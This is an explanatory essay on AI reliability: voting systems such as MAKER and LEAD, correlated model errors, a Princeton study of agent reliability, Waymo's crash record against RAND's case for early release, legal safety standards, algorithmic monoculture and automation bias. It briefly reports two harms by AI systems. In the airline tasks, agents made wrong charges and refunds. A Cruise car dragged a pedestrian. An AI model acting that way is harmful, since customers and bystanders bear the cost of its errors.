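MAKER, a system from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, is a striking demonstration of voting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (Cognizant, *Shattering the Illusion*, 2025). Leading models working alone had been failing with well under ten disks.

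MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects answers from several agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs slightly more than ten times as many votes.

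The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model with an error rate well below 1%, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. MAKER also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confusion in the model. MAKER made every move correctly. One move took 18 votes because several agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. When the researchers collected extra votes on that move afterwards, the correct answer's lead kept growing.

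Every MAKER agent received the strategy for solving the puzzle in its instructions, so the system did not have to work one out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also have produced the moves. They were testing whether a language model can carry out a known plan over a very long series of steps. It can, provided somebody can divide the plan into small steps that the model usually gets right.

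That condition fails in some much shorter puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. They again supplied the strategy. Even with voting, one-step agents using o4-mini failed beyond 11 pieces a side, a size that takes only 143 moves to solve. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

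LEAD, their alternative, accepts a move when the first votes all agree. When they disagree, it has the model play out eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, then takes a vote among the choices for the current move in those continuations. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 195-move puzzle in 76% of runs. A wrong move still gets through if the first votes agree on it. Pushkin and Abbé also didn't test MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, so their result is stronger evidence against voting on single steps than against MAKER as a whole.

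### When the voters share their mistakes

Using different models should help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves differ from model to model. But on other kinds of question, models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so perfect answer checking would have cut the error rate to 1.6%. Voting fell short of that because the model with the right answer was often outnumbered.

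*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared error costs. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then N votes are worth only as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 votes are worth about 2.9, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. For repeated answers from one model, voting ends up right on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is right. It removes the model's random slips and leaves its misconceptions.

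Voting may become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes an early experiment in which voting raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, but cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model's single answers improve.

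The value of repetition therefore depends a good deal on how much work it takes to check the results. With software tests and formal proofs, an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. Checking legal advice may require a lawyer to redo much of the research.

### How reliable are today's agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team excluded the other 24 airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark.

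Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some of the agents' tools fail and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering:

| Dimension | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use similar steps and cost about the same | Low in all models |
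| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, new formats and rewording | Good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but often poor at picking out the failures |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

Average success rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

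The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one would score well on that measure, and its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. On GAIA, the models' ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures had stagnated or worsened. It had improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance for deciding which answers to trust. Rule-following improved more clearly, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

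Part of the slow progress may come from the way the team scores reliability. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, the consistency of its results is scored as (2p − 1)², which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five drops from 1 to 0.04, even though most users would prefer the newer agent. The overall score also rewards taking the same steps in the same order, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. Most models also already handled faults and changed formats so well that they had little room to improve. Low consistency is still a problem for anyone who needs the same task done correctly every time.

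Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, that they used only one software setup for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. They keep safety out of the overall score so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. Where they could, they turned off the setting that makes a model vary its answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

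They argue that the less closely people supervise an agent, the more reliable it needs to be. When a programmer reviews an AI's code before using it, a bad suggestion is mostly a nuisance, but an unattended agent has no such reviewer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Even as an assistant, it saves time only if its work is quick enough to check. If a job takes a person an hour and checking takes 20 minutes, then checking everything and redoing one job in ten takes an average of 26 minutes per job. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 61 minutes, which is longer than doing the job without the agent.

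## Should a machine be allowed as soon as it is safer than a person?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to check its decisions, and it can't retry after a collision. It is also the machine whose mistakes are easiest to compare with people's, because American police have long recorded human drivers' crashes, and since 2021 companies have had to report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government. Governments can use these records to help decide how much safer than people a machine should be before it is allowed to do a dangerous job.

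### The case for not waiting

In 2017, RAND, an American research organization, published *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The report uses a model to compare releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It measures safety by deaths on the road.

The model doesn't predict how fast the cars will sell or improve. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, leave the user to supply those figures. The user also chooses how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, whether automated cars will encourage extra travel and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then works out each year's deaths with and without automated cars. In its simplest form, the calculation is

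lives saved in a year = M × s × h × (1 − r)

where M is the total number of miles, s is the share that automated cars drive, h is the human death rate per mile, and r is the automated cars' death rate as a fraction of the human one. Suppose Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and automated cars cover a tenth of the distance. Cars that are 10% safer then save about 330 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save about 2,900.

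Allowing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers may save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect, because small savings accumulate over the extra years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares the two policies in 500 possible futures. Early release saves more lives in most of them in the near term and in all of them over the long term. In one future, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 instead, they reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

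If every automated mile is safer than the human mile it replaces, each extra year of automated driving saves lives. Waiting can make up for the lost years only if it leads to cars that are better or sell faster. In RAND's results, waiting saved at best about as many lives as allowing the cars early, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide use. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible because they expected the software to learn mainly by driving many miles in varied conditions. Extra travel could also cancel out a small safety advantage. If people switch to a car that is 10% safer per mile and then travel more than about 11% further, the expected number of deaths rises.

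The model's inputs don't include a public backlash. Kalra warned that anger over one crash, even by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt". The RAND report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concedes that the 10% rule "may be too permissive given social expectations" and suggests that a middle ground might save the most lives. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, although RAND said that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

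In an earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra went further and considered allowing cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers, if early use would improve them fast enough. She also warned that if cars only had to be as safe as human drivers, manufacturers might make them no safer than that.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same places:

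| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The rates include crashes that were other drivers' fault. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes.

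The human crash rate is hard to estimate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has had to report even minor ones. Waymo started with police records and mileage figures for the areas where it operates, kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such adjustment, so they may make human drivers look safer than they are.

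Waymo did this analysis itself, using public crash reports and methods it had published in peer-reviewed journals. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate.

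The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Much of the difference comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the IIHS rate only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis work, while the IIHS analysis averages over the whole urban area. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, allowing for unreported crashes makes the two human rates nearly equal. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by either analysis, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the adjustment for location.

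Another difficulty is that many of the taxis have nobody inside who could be injured. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

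Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who complain that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet of older ones. The advantage might then come mostly from automatic emergency braking, which a human driver could have too. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, call this hidden help a "risk subsidy". Their *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) gives an example in which automatic braking makes a car much safer and the computer driver then makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car is still safer than average, but it would be safer with a person driving.

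This doesn't seem to have happened with Waymo. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, compared 25 million driverless miles with the record of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Waymo's record also casts doubt on RAND's assumption that self-driving cars need widespread use to improve a great deal. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, yet their injury rate is already more than 75% below that of human drivers. They still had to drive on public streets to improve this much, and Waymo's cities have little snow. But the record weakens the argument that cars must go on general sale when they are only 10% safer than human drivers if they are to become much safer.

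### Why deaths take so long to count

A car can pass the 75% mark on injuries without anyone knowing whether it has passed it on deaths. In the year before RAND released its model, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles it would take to find out. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the confidence one wants, the number of miles the cars must drive without any death is

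n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no deadlier than that, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

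Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by mid-2026, but that distance is enough only if no one has died in a crash involving its cars. The Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car ran over him. If crashes count regardless of fault, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week, so each further death adds roughly eight or nine months of driving.

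A record without fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS data. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as people would have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. One fatal crash in that distance would be good evidence that Waymo is safer than people, but three would be weak evidence, because a fleet as deadly as people would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

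Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough. If a government required proof of 75% fewer deaths before release, no company could supply it. The government has to rely on injuries and airbag deployments, and Koopman and Widen doubt how well less severe crashes predict deaths. They also point out that the software keeps changing, so the miles weren't all driven by the same version. A bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company reversed it.

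### Recalls, investigations and the end of Cruise

Regulators have continued to scrutinize Waymo despite its good average safety record. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars that were liable to hit gates, chains and similar barriers. That October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software again in December. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo itself paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

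Passing a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, so it hardly affects the crash rate. It is still alarming, because a driver who does it is relying on luck to avoid hitting a child. Koopman and Widen make the same point with a hypothetical case where automated cars halve all road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept this as a success, especially if a software change could prevent those deaths.

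What happened to Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, is the closest thing to a test of the backlash RAND feared. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

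Nobody outside the company can say whether Cruise's cars were safer than people on average. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo, among the companies in the study, published its mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its more serious driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but these percentages don't show how often either company's cars crashed per mile.

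The backlash ended Cruise's service but not the industry. Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, the year after Cruise stopped, nearly four-fifths of the total in the IIHS study. Uber's self-driving programme had also closed after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and other companies carried on. Regulators objected to Cruise's lack of candour as well as to the crash, so a company that had shown them the whole video might have survived.

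Suppose, using RAND's figures, that early release saves 1.1 million lives if all goes well and none if a backlash ends the technology for good, while waiting saves 580,000 for certain. By this rough estimate, early release saves more lives on average unless the chance of that backlash exceeds about 47%. If the backlash only delays the cars by 20 years, the result should be roughly the same as waiting. Cruise's collapse therefore shows that backlash is a serious risk to a company, but it is not strong evidence against early release.

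The public could still stop tolerating driverless cars. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports protests after Waymo cars hit animals, including a dog. A member of San Francisco's governing board asked state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow automated cars in their communities. Waymo now has about 4,000 cars, so shutting it down would take far more driverless taxis off the roads than Cruise's shutdown did.

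### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Liu and colleagues (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving cars and others the risk from human drivers, so the researchers could find the levels that the two groups were equally willing to accept. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to accept the risk from self-driving cars readily, it had to be about one hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

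RAND's early-release policy would allow cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, or about 1.1 times as safe, which is far less than these people wanted. Waymo's human benchmark has about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo does, and about 19 times as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths. On injuries, Waymo has passed the tolerable level but is still far from being a hundred times as safe as a human driver.

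Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied why people make such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than their own driving. Explaining the statistics did little to change their demands.

Some of these people are right about their driving. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers cover nearly all the miles and have the other 59% of fatal crashes, their rate is about 0.6 times the average. A car at 0.9 times the average would then be about 1.5 times as dangerous as a sober driver. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because sober drivers are also in some of the crashes that drunk drivers cause. But a careful person who hands over the driving to a car that is 10% safer than average may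 well become less safe.

The other reason was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they do better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in a paper on five experiments. Participants predicted, for example, how well business students would do, and a statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Each participant first saw the model's results, a person's results, both or neither, and then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's.

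Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Decades earlier, people were also reluctant to use Meehl's statistical formulas. In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot adjust the steering.

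People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Infobae reports that Waymo gives over 500,000 paid rides a week. Many people evidently find the cars safe enough to ride in, though the cyclists and pedestrians around the cars haven't chosen to take that risk.

### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

People who think the public's demands are irrational usually begin with the deaths that delay would cause. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Judging the cars against perfection instead of against human drivers is an example of what Demsetz called the nirvana approach. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars would have saved some of them,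 a regulator who kept the cars off the road to avoid blame for a machine's mistakes made the wrong choice.

Being better than the average driver is a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low" in its report on the IIHS study. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones, which the law doesn't allow. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a legitimate comparison but say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

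Consent is another reason for strictness, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to a driverless taxi. Human drivers impose risks on pedestrians too, so consent can't justify an absolute ban. The objection is strongest against Kalra's suggestion of allowing cars that are still worse than people, since pedestrians would bear extra risk now so that future pedestrians could be safer. Koopman and Widen call such a decision ethically controversial and ask how heavily to discount benefits that may never arrive.

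The extra risk may also fall on a particular group. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of cars that reduce deaths overall but kill more cyclists. Waymo's figures are reassuring, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm or contradict the cyclist figure. Averages can still miss smaller groups. Collision counts, for example, leave out patients whose ambulances are delayed. Interference with emergency vehicles was a highly emotional topic in the public comments to California's regulator about driverless taxis in San Francisco, which are analysed in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023).

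Accountability is harder to settle with crash data. A court can disqualify or imprison a reckless driver, but it can't punish software, so the victims of an automated car need a person or company to hold responsible. This is a good reason to make the company responsible from the first day, but a poor reason to keep a much safer car off the road, because people killed by human drivers gain nothing from knowing that somebody could be prosecuted.

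Most of these arguments therefore support strict rules about responsibility, dangerous habits and groups at special risk more than waiting for a very low average crash rate. The exception is the argument about drunk and distracted drivers, which supports comparing automated cars with drivers who are safer than average. Automated cars also share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them at once. Requiring them to be safer than humans by some margin is therefore more sensible than it would be for a single driver.

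Philosophers have had a similar argument about explanations. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?*, object to rules that would require algorithms to reveal their inner workings, because people can't reveal theirs. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she can't describe what happened in her brain, and her stated reasons may not be the ones that moved her. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should explain its decisions as a person would, in terms of reasons and aims.

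Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency*, reply that some situations justify demanding more transparency from the algorithm, and they discuss automated transport in particular. The school bus recalls show why. A court can decide what to do with a human driver who says she didn't notice the stop sign on the bus, but when an automated car misses the sign, engineers need to know which part of the system failed, because every other car with that software may miss it too. Zerilli's standard seems sufficient for telling a passenger why the car braked, but it wouldn't give engineers enough information to fix the fault in every car.

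### What the law compares a machine with

Lawmakers and courts have chosen quite different comparisons:

| Standard | Source | Test for the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Positive balance of risks | German government ethics commission, 2017 | Does less harm overall than human driving |
| Careful and competent driver | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
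| Preventable collisions | UN Regulation 157 | Causes no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision |
| Unreasonable risk | US federal safety law | Has no defect that creates an unreasonable risk |
| Negligence | Courts in the US, Britain and elsewhere | Took ordinary care in the particular incident |

The German commission's rule is the closest to RAND's. A government may license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. On that condition, risks that technology can't yet remove are acceptable. By itself, this test would allow a car that was 10% safer than the average human driver.

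Britain set a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for safer roads overall and for automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that excludes drunk and distracted drivers. The phrase comes from existing criminal law, which defines dangerous driving as driving far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorized car drives, and protects the person inside from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The government plans to have the full scheme running in 2027.

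The British standard meets the sober driver's objection, but it is harder to measure against than the average driver. Waymo uses a similar benchmark in simulations, a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It has not calculated a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. An official applying the Act will probably have to combine simulations, tests and a margin over the average driver, or require an advantage as large as Waymo's and not worry about the exact comparison.

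UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a person sits ready to take over, and many countries outside the US apply it. Its guidance uses a model of an attentive driver, with a fixed reaction time and braking strength, to decide which collisions are preventable. This test is much more precise than the "careful and competent" standard, but the model covers only a few situations, such as another car cutting in.

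The US has no federal test that an automated car must pass before it goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. NHTSA can force a recall if it finds a defect, without having to show that the car is worse than a human driver. Waymo could therefore face an investigation over school buses even though its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

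Courts judge negligence case by case. Koopman and Widen define it as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances, and they argue that courts should judge a computer driver the same way. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone can't defend herself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. If courts follow Koopman and Widen, a company whose car does the same will have to pay damages, however many injuries its other cars have avoided.

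## How can a system that errs less often than people do more harm?

Just as extra travel can cancel out the benefit of a safer car, extra use can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate AI system. How much harm a system does depends on how often people use it and how bad its mistakes are, as well as on how often it is wrong:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × average harm per error

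Suppose the staff of an advice service answer a million questions a year and get 2% wrong, or 20,000. An AI model gets only 1% wrong, but it is so cheap that people ask it five million questions a year, so it makes 50,000 errors. If each error does the same harm on average, the AI model does two and a half times as much harm in total as the staff. Halving the error rate reduces total harm only if use less than doubles.

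The model may still be worth having. On the first million questions, it makes 10,000 fewer errors than the staff did. It also answers four million questions that nobody would have answered before, getting 3.96 million right and 40,000 wrong. This extra use is worthwhile if 99 correct answers do more good than one wrong answer does harm. That is probably true of questions about train times, but not about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat.

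This calculation assumes that the extra questions are as valuable as the original ones. They may be worth less, since people didn't think them worth asking at the old price. But people who get no answer may guess, and some of their guesses would be wrong too. Errors may also harm someone other than the user, such as a customer whose refund is wrongly refused by a retailer's AI.

### When everyone relies on the same model

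Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. If each employer's recruiter wrongly rejects 20% of them, independently of the others, there are 2,000 wrongful rejections, but any given person has only about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten employers instead use the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10%, wrongful rejections halve to 1,000, but they all fall on the same 100 people, who get no offers. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the actual difference would be smaller.

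Employers can lose from this too, as the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in their 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates, each using either a shared algorithm or its own evaluator. The firms may hire worse people overall when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own evaluators. This is because a firm that chooses second gets the runner-up from the same flawed list, when its own evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. Each firm may still do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the others do, so competition won't necessarily solve the problem.

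As with voting, using models from different developers is only a partial remedy, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time.

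Each error can also do more harm when many happen at once. A hospital that misreads ten scans a day may find most of the mistakes when patients return. If a faulty software update makes it misread a thousand in one day, it may not have the staff to recall everyone in time.

### Mistakes that are worse, or that nobody is looking for

A system that errs less often than people can do more harm if its errors are worse. If a clerk makes errors in 2% of cases and each error costs $100, the errors cost an average of $2 per case. If an AI system makes errors in only 1% of cases but each costs $500, the average is $5 per case. A machine may also make a bad situation worse in a way that a person rarely would. When the Cruise car in San Francisco tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it, it followed a routine that is usually safe. Most human drivers who knew they had just hit someone would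 have stayed where they were.

A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for some groups. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. The highest error rate among the three programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Other systems have much less of this problem, or none. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms (breast X-rays) from Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. A buyer therefore has to check each system for differences between groups.

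Organizations also design their checks around the mistakes people make. A senior lawyer who reads a junior colleague's memo looks for weak reasoning and probably doesn't expect invented cases. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% and 33% in two AI legal research tools.

People also judge work by how well it is written, but good writing has become a less informative sign of quality. Bauer also cites Galdin and Silbert's study of an online job market. Before language models arrived, a freelancer's written application slightly helped predict whether they would complete the job successfully. Afterwards, it was practically no help. Park, in *AI Safety Under Uncertainty*, argues that polished AI output leads people to skip careful review, though he doesn't measure how often this happens.

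### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Many organizations have a person check the AI's output for errors. This helps only if the person catches them, and people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

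| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, so reviewers can also introduce errors. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. But if reviewers corrected the 50,000 errors in the advice service example at the very experienced radiologists' rate of 45.5%, about 27,000 would remain, still more than the staff made before.

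Experience mattered more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each group made only 30 readings with AI and 30 without, so this is weak evidence that false AI reports don't mislead experts.

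People can also trust AI too little. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with what they already knew.

Adding a human reviewer can make a good AI system perform worse. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Singh and colleagues note that this shortfall appeared especially where the AI outperformed the people. They also describe a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to a language model reasoned about diagnoses no better than doctors without it, although the model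 did well by itself.

### When does AI do better alone?

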